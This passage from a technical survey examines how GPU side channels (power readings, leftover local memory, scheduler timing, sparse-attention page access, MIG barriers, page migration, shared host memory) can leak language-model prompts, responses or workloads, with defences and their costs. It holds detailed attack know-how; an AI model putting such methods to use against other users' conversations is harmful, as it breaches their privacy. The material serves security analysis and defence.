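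These results come from one GPU and one model with 168 million weights, hundreds of times smaller than a 70-billion-weight model. The probe also did not measure the current the GPU draws through its slot. The signal was not entirely stable over time. A reference built from four minutes of decode flagged 11% of the remaining windows in the same run and 29% of decode windows from other days, so a usable reference has to cover several days.

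A GPU's own sensors may be enough to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine driver readings once a second on nine types of GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, and used them to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The readings included memory use and clock speeds as well as power and temperature, so power alone might be less accurate.

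### Why individual tokens disappear

A whole-card power measurement adds up the draw of thousands of circuits. If 10,000 identical units start working at the same moment, the change in total power is 10,000 times the change in one unit. If the units instead vary independently with the data they process, their ups and downs mostly cancel, and the total typically varies by only √10,000, or 100, times as much as one unit. Changes that affect every unit at once are therefore easier to detect, because their effect on total power is about 100 times larger. Examples include starting a training step and switching from prefill to decode.

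Data can substantially change a GPU's total power draw when it affects all the units in the same way. For example, random numbers raised an A100's average power by 67%. The power drawn for two ordinary words in a chatbot's answer is unlikely to differ that much.

Capacitors and voltage regulators then smooth the signal. When the chip suddenly needs more current, nearby capacitors supply it first, and the regulators gradually refill them. The current in the cable therefore follows an average of the chip's demand. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, less than 1.5% of the signal's power lay above 20 kHz during both training and inference. A simple electrical filter with a 20 kHz cutoff would weaken a 1 GHz fluctuation, roughly the speed of a GPU's clock, about 50,000-fold. Real power circuits are more complicated, and the workloads themselves probably produce mostly slow changes, but either way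 little fine detail reaches the cable.

The sampling rate also limits what the measurements can reveal. Generating one token with a model of eight billion 16-bit weights requires reading 16 GB from memory, which takes 8 milliseconds at two terabytes a second. The table applies this token time to three of the measurements.

| Measurement | Time between values | Tokens produced in that time |
|---|---|---|
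| Chaudhuri and colleagues, driver readings | 143 ms | About 18 |
| A100's built-in sensor | 100 ms | About 12, of which the sensor measures about 3 |
| Kimpson, current probe | 0.005 ms | 0.0006, or 1,600 values per token |

No analysis could recover a response from the built-in sensor's readings at this rate. Even if the sensor could distinguish every hundredth of a watt up to 300 watts, each reading would have only 30,000 possible values. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so one reading couldn't always identify a single token, let alone 12.

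A fast external probe avoids this problem but not the other two. Kimpson's probe would record about 100 values during the last multiplication of Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090, compared with millions in the attack on the Raspberry Pi.

The length of a response is a more realistic target. If power stays high for four seconds after prefill and each token takes 8 milliseconds, the model has produced about 500 tokens. With a sensor that updates every 100 milliseconds, the estimate could be off by about 12 tokens at each end. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) uses the same principle with delays in shared memory. The attacker learns how duration relates to length on one process, then uses that relationship to estimate length on another. None of the power studies tested whether response length can be estimated this way, and batching would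 make it much harder, because the GPU keeps working for other users after one response ends.

The time per token can also indicate the model's size. An attacker who measured 8 milliseconds per token on a GPU that reads two terabytes a second could estimate that the model has about 16 GB of weights. Large batches would inflate the estimate because the GPU also has to read every user's KV cache.

An attacker can compensate for a slow power sensor by repeating the same work. Fu and colleagues estimated users' ages from the power draw of an A100, whose sensor updates only about every 100 milliseconds, though they read it every 20. For each recording, they had the GPU process the same eight tokens on 20 or more copies of a stored session, so that tiny differences in work added up to a measurable delay. They also describe PLATYPUS, an earlier attack that recovered encryption keys from a CPU's slow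 power readings by running many encryptions during each reading.

### Who can read the power

A customer may be able to read the power draw of a card they share with others. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU mode, or MIG, divides a card between customers, but the power sensor measures the whole card. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that a customer in one partition can read this sensor. Fu and colleagues confirmed this on an A100, where an ordinary user in a container with access to only one small partition could read the whole card's power draw.

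The data centre's operator can read every card's power draw and attach instruments to the cables. Someone who controls only the power supply to a server or rack gets a weaker signal, because each card's draw is mixed with everything else on that supply. Eight H100s at their full 700 watts draw 5,600 watts, so a 100-watt change on one of them is less than 2% of their total, and a smaller share still once the rest of the server is counted. The electricity company measures only the whole site. In a 100-megawatt data centre, a 300-watt change on one card is three millionths of the total, far too small to pick out a user's request.

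Thousands of GPUs training one model raise and lower their power draw together. They compute, then wait while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a site with one dominant job. With two power readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They had no measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger an alarm.

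The obvious defence against other customers is to restrict access to the sensor. Nvidia told Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should disable these readings for sensitive uses such as MIG and confidential computing, and Linux restricted access to CPU power readings after the PLATYPUS attack. But customers also use the readings to reduce their energy use. Yang and colleagues cite work that used them to make signal processing more efficient and to study machine learning's carbon emissions. Without the readings, customers would have to rely on the cloud provider's figures.

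Less frequent readings would preserve most of this benefit, but they wouldn't hide the workload, since Rahman and Tajdari needed only one reading a second. A better compromise might be to give each customer a power estimate based only on their own activity. Some older Nvidia cards already estimate power from activity inside the chip instead of measuring it. None of these limits would stop someone measuring current with a clamp on the power cable. To prevent that, an operator would need something like a power-line filter.

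### Checking a declared workload

The same leak could help an outside inspector enforce an agreement that allows a company to run AI models but not to train new ones. The company controls the driver and could falsify its readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp propose that the inspector own the probe. Kimpson's method also compares measurements with recordings of the company's declared work. The inspector would have to supervise those recordings, because any training that ran during them would become part of the detector's baseline for normal work.

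*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers as the data-centre simulation, derives an upper limit on how much undeclared computation could fit within a measured power trace. It addresses the amount of work rather than the kind. Kimpson reports that the limit becomes much tighter if the inspector can rerun the declared work and measure it.

A company that disables the sensors or filters its power lines to protect customers from eavesdropping also removes evidence that this kind of inspection could use. This conflict is limited because an inspector doesn't need the fastest instrument. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings from about 10 million samples a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. An agreement could require a slow meter, which would still distinguish training from inference while giving the inspector less data from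 which to reconstruct users' conversations.

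## Responses left behind in GPU memory

An attacker who can run a program on the same GPU as a victim may be able to read the victim's data directly if the GPU doesn't clear its memory between programs. In January 2024, the US security firm Trail of Bits reported this flaw (CVE-2023-4969) in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, in a disclosure titled *LeftoverLocals*. In the paper version, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) describe how they used the flaw to reconstruct a chatbot's response from another user's session.

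### How one program reads another's data

The flaw concerns local memory, which Nvidia calls shared memory. It is a small, fast memory inside each of a GPU's processor clusters, where programs keep data they need repeatedly. A neural network runs as a long series of small GPU programs, each doing one step, such as a matrix multiplication. When a program finishes, the GPU assigns its local memory to the next program, which may belong to someone else. On the affected GPUs, the old values stayed there until a program overwrote them. Most programs write to this memory before reading it, so the old values don't affect them, but a malicious program can read the memory first and copy what the previous program left.

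Sorensen and Khlaaf tested for the flaw with two programs that should have had no access to each other's data. One filled the local memory with a recognisable number, such as 123, and the other looked for that number. If the second program found it reliably, the GPU was vulnerable.

The amount of leaked data depends on the size of the local memory. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a gaming card, has 84 clusters with 64 KB each, or about 5.5 MB. An attacker can copy all of it after a single GPU program runs. For a model with seven billion weights, Trail of Bits put the total at about 181 MB per query. That is 5.5 MB for each of the 33 layers they count in the model, so the figure seems to describe one pass, which produces one token. A long response would leak far more, although much of the data would be repeated weights.

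### From leftover numbers to a response

The attacker first has to identify the model. Sorensen and Khlaaf estimate that about half of the data each layer leaves behind is weights and half is the layer's inputs. Over a whole pass, the attacker would therefore recover about 80 MB of weights, at most about 2% of the compressed model that Sorensen and Khlaaf used. They assume this is enough to recognise a public model, which the attacker can then download in full.

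The attacker then waits for the last multiplication, *z* = *Wh*, the same step that leaked from the Raspberry Pi. The table *W*, at about 128 MB, is too large for local memory, but the hidden state *h* fits. Fast software keeps *h* there because it multiplies every row of *W* by *h*. The attacker copies *h*, multiplies it by the public table and gets the scores for the next token. Repeating this for every pass reveals the response word by word.

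Sorensen and Khlaaf made this easier by changing the victim's software. They ran the model in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers. Its version of the last multiplication left partial sums in local memory instead of *h*, so they replaced it with a more conventional version that stores *h*. They write that an attacker could get the same result from the partial sums with more complicated algebra. This is plausible, since each sum is a known combination of the unknown numbers in *h*, but the attacker would need enough different sums to solve for all of them, and Sorensen and Khlaaf didn't demonstrate this version of the attack.

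The flaw is much less useful for stealing a secret model. Each layer leaves behind only the pieces of its weights that the clusters handled last. Those would probably be much the same in every pass, so watching for longer might not reveal many more.

### Exact data, imperfect timing

Unlike a radio or power recording, leftover memory contains the numbers themselves, so the attacker doesn't need to average recordings or practise on a similar device. One exact copy of *h* is enough, and the attack works equally well for any word in any conversation, whereas the Raspberry Pi attack was much weaker on words the attacker hadn't profiled.

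Sorensen and Khlaaf trace some of the errors in their reconstruction to timing. If the attacker's program ran twice before the model produced its next token, the same word appeared twice. If it ran too late, a word was missing. The program sometimes copied other data instead of *h*, which produced a nonsense token. It could also copy a damaged version of *h*, which tended to produce a related word. In their published example, "Facebook" appeared in a list of company names in place of the correct name. They describe the reconstruction as accurate but report no error rate.

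They also didn't try to recover the prompt. Exact hidden states should be a much better starting point for that than the radio estimates from the Pi, especially for methods that combine information from several steps of a response, like Nazir and colleagues'.

### Which GPUs leaked

Sorensen and Khlaaf list 14 devices from seven vendors. The table combines their results with the vendors' replies at the time, including statements collected by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws.

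| Vendor | Result of the tests | Vendor's response by early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak on two graphics cards and one processor with a built-in GPU | Confirmed the flaw and was still looking into fixes |
| Apple | Leak on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and a MacBook Air M2 | Said that its A17 and M3 chips contain fixes |
| Qualcomm | Leak on two phones | Issued a firmware patch for some devices |
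| Imagination | No leak on the one phone tested, but Google found it on other devices | Released a fix in December 2023 |
| Arm | Leftover values on three devices | Said that the values came from the same program, not another one |
| Nvidia | No leak on an RTX 4070 | Said that its products are not affected |
| Intel | No leak on a small desktop computer | Did not reply to Trail of Bits |

Apple replied only three days before publication. By then its iPad seemed to be patched, but the MacBook Air still leaked. Microsoft told CERT/CC that it considered the behaviour "by design".

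Nvidia may have done well because it already knew about the problem. Trail of Bits suggest that it did, since researchers had previously found such leaks on its GPUs. Wang and Oswald describe several earlier attacks that read leftover data from GPU memory, including one that recovered images from other programs. But one gaming card that didn't leak is little evidence about the rest of Nvidia's range, for which the main evidence is the company's own statement.

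### Clearing memory and what it costs

Overwriting the memory with zeros before another program can use it stops this leak completely, because the old values no longer exist. Shielding and added noise, by contrast, only make an attack on emissions harder.

Memory has to be cleared before another program can read it. One set of Linux drivers for AMD cards already wiped local memory after each program, but the wipe was a separate GPU program in the same queue, so an attacker's program could run before it and read the data. Trail of Bits therefore recommends that the GPU treat the calculation and the wipe as a single step that nothing can interrupt.

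Software developers can also clear the memory themselves by writing zeros to it at the end of each GPU program. However, the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, may leave out this step if nothing reads the zeros afterwards. Most developers also rely on libraries whose GPU code they have never seen, which makes clearing the memory harder.

AMD's bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, describes an optional mode that stops different processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. In a January 2024 statement quoted in ITPro's *GPU memory vulnerability could allow hackers to access LLM responses*, AMD said the mode would clear local memory and arrive by March, but it began releasing the mode in May. The mode is off by default, so a card with the latest driver can still leak until an administrator turns it on.

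AMD gives no figures for the slowdown, but expects it to depend mainly on how many processes would otherwise have run in parallel, and less on the clearing. A rough calculation supports this. At 19 terabytes a second, the speed of an A100's shared memory, writing zeros over 5.5 MB takes about 0.3 microseconds. Even a thousand wipes per token would add only 0.3 milliseconds to the roughly 8 milliseconds a model with eight billion weights needs to produce the token. The real delay would be longer because each program has to wait for the wipe, but making customers take turns probably slows the server much more. Turning the mode on would barely slow a server that runs one model for one company, but such a server also needs it least.

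The fixes took a long time to reach some users. AMD updated the driver that separates virtual machines on its MI300X, a data-centre GPU, in May 2024. It released the Windows driver for the RX 7900 XT's generation in June 2025, nearly 17 months after the disclosure. When AMD last revised its bulletin, in July 2025, its target for fixing several older cards was October 2025. Red Hat, a Linux company, tracks the flaw in Keshri's *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (2023). That entry still had the status "new" in September 2025, though this doesn't prove that Red Hat customers' systems still leak.

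### Later flaws in other kinds of memory

A GPU has several kinds of memory, and clearing one doesn't clear the others. AMD's August 2024 bulletin, *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, covers a leak of image data from registers, which researchers at the Technical University of Berlin discovered. AMD responded with the same optional mode. The bulletin's February 2026 revision still listed a target date of October 2025 for some older cards, and no release date.

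A flaw that AMD disclosed in February 2025 is potentially more serious for language models. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* reports that its Linux drivers didn't properly clear global memory, the GPU's large main memory, which holds the weights and the KV cache. Llama 2 7B's cache takes up half a megabyte per token, so a 1,000-token conversation needs about 500 MB, roughly 90 times the RX 7900 XT's entire local memory. An attacker who received that memory intact could get the keys and values for the whole conversation at once, instead of catching each token as the model produced it. The bulletin doesn't mention anyone recovering a conversation this way. Linux has included a fix since version 6.10, and AMD lists its Instinct data-centre GPUs, from the MI100 to the MI300X, as unaffected.

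Nvidia's Linux driver has also had a flaw that could expose sensitive memory if an attacker exploits the timing of two operations, according to *CVE-2026-24198* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. The entry doesn't specify whether the exposed data comes from GPU memory, or whether it was left behind by earlier programs.

Clearing memory between programs also doesn't protect users who share one program. A chat service typically runs a single serving program that divides the KV cache into pages and reassigns them as conversations end. The GPU and its driver don't clear these pages, because they stay within the same program. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical faulty serving program that passes a page with a banking customer's data to a creative-writing session without clearing it. For the data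 to leak, the writing session would also need some way to read the old values before overwriting them.

Copies can also remain in the host computer's memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test in which 12 users took turns using the same serving program. A snapshot of the program's memory afterwards still contained 110 readable copies of prompts from 11 of them. Reading that memory normally requires control of the serving program or the host, so another GPU customer couldn't do it. But even after an operator clears the GPU, users' prompts may remain in plain text in the host's memory.

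### Who can run a program on the same GPU

The attacker needs permission to run programs on the victim's GPU, and must run them while the victim is using it. A program in another user's account is enough, without administrator rights or physical access. ITPro wrongly reports that physical access is required, paraphrasing an AI ethics engineer whom it quotes as saying that the attacker needs direct access to the GPU. Trail of Bits considers reading the leftover data simple enough for an amateur programmer.

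Web pages seem unable to carry out this attack because WebGPU, which gives them access to the GPU, clears local memory before they can read it. On phones, Sorensen and Khlaaf generally couldn't run a GPU program in the background while another app was in use. The attack did work when they ran two apps side by side or switched quickly between them.

In a data centre, an attacker's access depends on how the operator shares its GPUs. A customer who rents a whole GPU shares it with no one, and Trail of Bits think that large cloud providers are unlikely to share one without strict partitioning. But they found the leak on Linux servers with several users, even between containers, which are meant to isolate programs on the same machine. *GPUHammer* (2025), which studies a different memory flaw, describes cloud systems where customers take turns on one GPU, and newer "serverless" services that may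 divide it more finely. University clusters and companies that share a few GPUs among many employees are also plausible targets.

Users of a large chat service send text, not GPU programs, so they can't carry out this attack through the chat window. An attacker would first have to get a program onto the server, for example by hiding it in a software library that the operator installs. That program might have easier ways to read the conversations than searching leftover memory, unless the operator had confined it to its own account or container.

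Batching would make the attack harder. When a server processes 32 users together, their hidden states may not all fit in a cluster's local memory at once. The software then works through them in slices, and the attacker might find only the last slice of each. A missing part of *h* can change which token scores highest, so the reconstructed text would be less reliable. Unlike with radio emissions, other users don't add noise, because each user's numbers have their own place in memory.

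The risk also depends on the GPU. Nvidia says that LeftoverLocals doesn't affect its products, and *GPUHammer* puts the company's share of the cloud market at almost 90%. For customers who need more assurance, Nvidia also offers confidential computing, a hardware protection meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading the data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this mode erases sensitive data from GPU memory before anyone else can use that memory.

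## What other customers on the same hardware can learn

Clearing memory stops a co-tenant from reading what a victim's program left behind, but not from noticing delays while that program runs. Two programs on one machine may compete for a cache, a memory controller or the driver's time, and each can detect the other by timing its own work. How much the delays reveal depends on which hardware the customers share and whether the victim's text affects how the program uses that hardware.

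### Ways to share a GPU

By default, programs on an Nvidia GPU take turns. Kim, Lim and colleagues describe in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* how a scheduler in the chip gives each program a time slice, during which it has the GPU to itself. This wastes capacity when a program needs only a fraction of the chip, so Nvidia also offers Multi-Process Service, a mode that runs several programs at once.

MIG, available since the A100, goes further by partitioning the hardware. According to *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, it splits a GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own processor clusters, L2 cache, memory controllers and memory. Programs in different instances run at the same time and shouldn't be able to slow one another down.

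When programs take turns on a GPU, a spy can measure how long another customer's program runs. Suppose that a time slice lasts at most 2 milliseconds and that the spy runs an empty loop needing 3 milliseconds. The GPU interrupts the loop after 2 milliseconds, runs the victim's program, and then finishes the loop. If the loop took 4.8 milliseconds from start to finish, the victim's program ran for 1.8 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues made many such measurements while a GPU trained one of 20 neural networks. They identified the network with an average F1 score of 94.4%, a measure that counts both wrong identifications and missed ones. The score fell as low as 50.2% when the number of other programs on the GPU kept changing.

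The same method identified with 92.8% accuracy which of 200 websites a browser was displaying. But a time slice shows only how long the victim worked, so the method is a poor way to recover words.

### When memory addresses depend on the words

A spy who watches a cache learns roughly which addresses the victim has read. Most of a language model's work involves the same addresses whatever the user writes, because every pass reads all the weights and ordinary attention reads the whole KV cache. The embedding table lookup is an exception, because each token has its own row. In Llama 3.2 1B, a row holds 2,048 numbers and takes up 4 KB. A spy who detects that a particular row has just entered the cache knows which token the model is processing.

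Chen, Du and colleagues' *SPARLEAK* (2026) lists two attacks on language models from 2025 that exploited this lookup through a CPU's shared cache. Adiletta and Sunar's *Spill The Beans* detected which rows the model used while writing its response. *I Know What You Said* also recovered the order of the lookups, and revealed information about prompts as well as responses. The order is easier to recover for a response because the model looks up one new token per pass, whereas it can look up a whole prompt at once.

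Both attacks need the CPU to perform the lookup. When the GPU does it, the CPU's cache no longer shows which row the model used. Ordinary attention on a GPU leaks little that a spy could use instead, but a popular way of speeding up attention does leak useful information.

### How sparse attention reveals a pattern

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long conversations. Sparse attention first estimates which earlier tokens matter most, then reads the keys and values of only those. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model reads a tenth of a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. The choice of tokens depends on the text, so the memory addresses the model reads do too. Given the same instructions, the model read different parts of them for a question about obesity than for one about asthma. Even the output tokens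 "health" and "healthy" produced different patterns.

Chen and colleagues' attack, SparLeak, targets services that put a fixed, public instruction before every user's question. The service keeps the instruction's part of the KV cache in the same place and reuses it for each request, so the spy, an ordinary program on the same unpartitioned GPU, can monitor the same stretch of memory every time.

Another customer on the same GPU can't see individual tokens, because the GPU manages memory in pages of 64 KB to 2 MB. Chen and colleagues put one token's keys and values at 10 to 30 KB per layer, so a page holds one layer's keys and values for two to about 200 tokens.

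During prefill, the spy uses the L2 cache to roughly count the victim's total reads of each page. The more often the victim reads a page, the more of the spy's data it pushes out of the cache.

During decode, the spy needs a separate measurement for each token. It uses the translation lookaside buffer, a small store where the GPU keeps the locations of recently used pages. When the victim reads a page, it can push out the entry for one of the spy's pages, and the spy's next access to that page takes longer. From these delays, the spy can tell whether the victim read each page on roughly every pass.

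The software then estimates which tokens within each page the model read, using general patterns in sparse attention, such as the tendency of heavily read pages to contain a few very popular tokens. For Llama 3 8B with one type of sparse attention, this step raised the accuracy of identifying an illness from 67.1% to 84.1%. The step can't add information about the victim's text, because it uses only the page readings and these general patterns. The improvement must come from putting the readings into a form that the classifier can learn from more easily, and a better classifier might do as well without this step.

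### What SparLeak recovered

Chen and colleagues tested LongChat-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B on one Nvidia L20 with 48 GB of memory, running each model with three types of sparse attention. In the first attack, the spy uses the prefill readings to infer facts about the user's question, choosing each from a fixed list of options.

| Attribute | Possible answers | Average accuracy | Range over nine combinations |
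|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 60 | 88.4% | 80.5–98.8% |
| Age group | 8 | 87.5% | 62.0–99.8% |
| Blood type | 8 | 86.5% | 55.2–99.8% |
| Entity in a financial question | 70 | 87.3% | 80.3–94.8% |
| Area of law | 15 | 92.2% | 87.6–95.6% |
| Location in a legal question | 20 | 87.1% | 82.3–91.9% |

The attack averaged 90.9% over all ten attributes. It averaged about 95.5% when the sparse attention used a small trained network to choose the tokens, and 86.4% when the model chose them from its own internal activity. Chen and colleagues suggest that choosing tokens more accurately also gives the spy a clearer signal. If so, improvements to sparse attention could make the leak worse.

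The questions were easier to classify than real ones would be. The health data contained only attribute values, and the researchers turned these into questions using templates written by a language model. They split the 5,000 questions into training and test sets, but training and test questions could share a template. A real patient might also mention two illnesses, or describe symptoms without naming any. Still, the accuracy for 60 illnesses is far above the 1.7% expected from guessing among equally common ones, so the readings carry information about the subject of the question.

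The second attack recovers the response. A classifier predicts each token from the decode readings at that step and earlier ones. It got 87.3% of tokens right on average, and more than 80% in every combination of model, attention type and dataset. At the average rate, a 300-token response would contain about 38 wrong tokens. If errors were independent, a ten-token phrase would be entirely correct about a quarter of the time. Many such responses would be quite readable, so this attack did much better on ordinary text than the radio attack on the Raspberry Pi.

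However, the classifier can output only tokens that appeared in the attacker's own practice responses for the same task. Unusual names and account numbers, which may be the most sensitive parts of an answer, are the most likely to be missing from this set. A limited set also makes guessing easier, particularly when many answers follow the same pattern, so the 87.3% is not comparable with the result of an attack that ranks the full vocabulary.

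The spy also had plenty of time, because the models took 50 to 70 milliseconds per token. On a server that needed only 8 milliseconds, the spy would have to check the same pages much faster.

Batching would be a bigger problem for SparLeak. All users in a batch share the instruction's KV cache, so a page shows up as read if any of their requests reads it. If each request reads a given page one time in five, and a batch has 32 independent requests, at least one of them reads the page 99.9% of the time. Nearly every page would then show up as read at every step, and the pattern that identifies the token would disappear. The prefill attack uses counts, so batching might affect it somewhat less, but the counts would mix several users' questions.

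SparLeak depends less on public weights than the attack on the Pi does. If the model is public, the attacker can train on a copy, which took about an hour of GPU time for the attributes and 13 to 20 hours for the tokens. If the model is secret, the attacker can instead send their own questions to the victim's service while the spy records. Chen and colleagues also trained classifiers this way, and these averaged 91.0% for attributes and 86.7% for tokens. The attacker then needs only permission to use the service and a place on the same GPU. The spy slowed the victim by less than 8% in the worst case, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

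### What it costs to hide the pattern

Chen and colleagues tested a defence that replaces some of the chosen tokens with random ones. The table gives the attack's success, averaged over attributes and tokens, and the model's ROUGE score, which measures how closely its answers match reference answers.

| Model | No defence | 10% replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B | 89.5%; 0.43 | 85.4%; 0.38 | 76.2%; 0.21 |
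| Llama 3 8B | 90.1%; 0.48 | 84.9%; 0.35 | 72.7%; 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2%; 0.42 | 87.3%; 0.37 | 76.0%; 0.26 |

With 30% of the tokens replaced, Llama's score falls by two thirds and the attack still succeeds nearly three times in four, so an operator who can't isolate customers would do better to switch sparse attention off for sensitive conversations. The model would then read the whole KV cache whatever the user wrote, but respond more slowly. Reading extra pages to even out the pattern is a compromise that keeps the answers intact but loses some of the speed.

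Chen and colleagues also suggest partitioning the cache and the TLB between customers. They report no response from Nvidia.

### Memory barriers across MIG partitions

MIG already gives each customer a separate part of the L2 cache, which should stop SparLeak's attack on prompts. Gu and colleagues confirmed on an H100 that a program in one partition can't push data out of another partition's cache. They also describe earlier work showing that partitions share the TLB on GPUs of the A100's generation, and cite Nvidia's statement that the H100's generation prevents the resulting leak. SparLeak's attack on responses might therefore still work on a partitioned A100, but nobody has reported testing it, and the attack in the earlier work succeeded only while the victim was loading a model.

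Gu and colleagues found another way for information to leak between partitions. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. On the H100, some barriers also cause activity in the caches of all the other partitions. The driver appears to issue these barriers whenever a program starts a new calculation on the GPU, which language models do very often. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model from 2021, started about 19,000 calculations.

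The effect makes a neighbouring spy's memory reads take only about 0.7% longer, or roughly 11 clock cycles out of 1,570, when the spy issues thousands of them at once. With ordinary reads, noise in individual measurements hides this difference. Gu and colleagues found a less common type of read whose timing is steady enough to show it clearly.

They used the delays to tell 20 language models apart, with an F1 score of 94.3%. They could also distinguish prefill from decode, because prefill consists of longer calculations that start less often. They could then work out the number of tokens in the response from how long decode lasted. For GPT-Neo responses of 30 to 100 tokens, they got the exact number 97.4% of the time. This precision isn't surprising, since a response of 31 tokens took about 1.8 seconds, or nearly 60 milliseconds per token, and the spy took a reading every 0.2 milliseconds.

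Prompt length is harder to estimate than response length. A longer prompt makes prefill longer, but Llama 3.2 1B finished prefill too quickly for the attack to work well. Together, the prompt and response lengths can suggest the type of task. A long prompt with a short response might be a request for a summary, though the lengths wouldn't reveal the subject of the document.

These results assume that the model serves one request at a time. In a larger batch, the spy could see several responses end but couldn't tell which user each belonged to. Gu and colleagues argue that MIG suits lightly loaded models, where single requests are common. That is probably right for a company's internal tool, but a busy service would have good reason to batch requests even on a partition.

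The attack also depends on the GPU generation. It works on the H100 and H200. On the older A100 and A30, starting a calculation doesn't trigger the barriers, so a normal language model leaks little. A deliberate sender can still trigger them, so the covert channel works there too. On the H100, that channel carries up to 1,570 bits per second. Each token in Llama's vocabulary takes 17 bits to identify, so a planted program could send about 90 tokens a second to another partition, but the mechanism reveals none of the text without a cooperating sender.

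Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia in June 2025. Nvidia acknowledged the report, asked them to keep the findings secret for three months, and lifted the restriction that October. Gu and colleagues mention no fix. As a defence, they suggest that a customer either rent a second partition and issue random barriers from it, or combine many short calculations into fewer long ones. A second partition costs money, and rewriting the calculations is difficult when they come from Nvidia's closed-source libraries.

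Shared parts other than the power sensor also leak information across partitions. Fu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, *Veiled Pathways*, that identified a neighbour's language model from the driver's figures for traffic between the GPU and the host.

### Page migration on a combined chip

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied Nvidia's GH200, which joins a CPU to an H100-generation GPU with a very fast link. The GPU can read the host's memory directly. If it reads the same region 256 times, the driver moves the page the GPU is using into GPU memory, where access is faster. The researchers found that 256 hardware counters track these reads and that all the MIG partitions share them.

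This creates two channels. In one, a receiver reads a page almost often enough to trigger a move, waits, and then makes the remaining reads needed. If a sender in another partition has meanwhile used enough other pages to take over the counter, the page stays where it is. By allowing or preventing the move, the sender can transmit 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate.

The other channel uses the driver, which handles page moves for every partition, so one customer's moves take longer when another customer keeps the driver busy. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent 8,100 bits per second this way with an error rate of 4%, but only about half of their attempts succeeded because they couldn't reliably control how busy the driver was. When it works, the channel could carry about 475 tokens per second before error correction, far faster than most chatbots write.

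Without a cooperating sender, the driver's delays revealed much less. The researchers trained a classifier on the delays to identify which of 20 language models was running, and it was up to 94% accurate. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained it on a machine at one provider and tested it on a machine at another, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. This test is more realistic than most in this field. But the classifier used the burst of activity when a model loads, which a long-running chat server produces only when it starts.

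The most eye-catching result, an estimate of prompt length with an average error of 4.6 tokens, doesn't show that a spy can measure the length of a prompt. Nazaraliyev and colleagues estimated the prompt and response lengths together, using Gemma 3 1B and one request at a time. Most of their 20 prompts had between 8 and 18 tokens, so guessing 11 every time would usually have been off by less than 4.6 tokens. Nearly all the variation in length came from the responses, which ranged from 9 to 128 tokens. The test recordings also seem to have used the same 20 prompts as the training recordings.

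Response length would be even harder to estimate on a normal server. The attack finds the end of a response by detecting that the victim's program is shutting down, but a chat server keeps running between requests. The victim in these tests was also slow, taking about 0.3 seconds per token, so an error of 4.6 tokens is about 1.4 seconds. If a server produced a token every 8 milliseconds and the timing error stayed the same, the estimate would be off by about 175 tokens.

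The driver's delays can also expose customers who don't use the GPU. Heavy use of CPU memory can hold up page moves, and these delays were enough to identify, with up to 89% accuracy, which of 25 standard CPU programs was running.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it doesn't consider them a security issue. It argued that the leak is coarse and that untrusted customers don't share NVLink, which connects the two halves of the chip. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require the victim and the spy to share that link. Calling the leak coarse is fair for the language-model results but less convincing for the covert channels, because a partition that can send its neighbour thousands of bits per second isn't isolated in the way a security-conscious customer would expect.

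### Separate GPUs with shared host memory

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the shared cache and TLB, but GPUs in the same server may still use the same host memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* describes a spy that repeatedly reads its own buffer in host memory and times the reads. When a victim on another GPU transfers data through the same memory controller, the reads take longer.

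The delay to the spy's reads depends more on how many different pages the victim uses than on how much data it moves. At 4 GB a second, a victim that kept reusing a small region had almost no effect, while one that spread the same traffic over a large region delayed the reads by about 80 nanoseconds. This is probably because the server has to look up the location of each new page in tables that are also in host memory, which creates extra traffic.

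A cooperating sender could transmit only 20 bits per second, or about one token per second. Without cooperation, the spy estimated response lengths by timing the delays. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, so they ordered the responses from shortest to longest almost perfectly. The spy could also often tell whether the model had refused to answer, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%, where guessing would score 50%. A refusal suggests that the user asked for something forbidden. But the spy infers refusals from length alone, so it can't detect them in models whose refusals are as long as their answers.

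The victim also has to send data to host memory steadily, as it does when a model is too large for its GPU and keeps part of its data in host memory. Widely used serving software that transferred its data in short bursts didn't leak enough to detect. Even with steady traffic, the whole attack worked on only about two thirds of newly started victim programs. It failed on the rest mostly because the spy had trouble separating one request from the next.

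This channel has a simple defence on servers with two processors, each with its own memory. When the victim and the spy used different memory controllers, the delay fell from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one nanosecond. An operator could therefore assign customers who don't trust each other to separate processors and memory.

### Whether strangers really share a GPU

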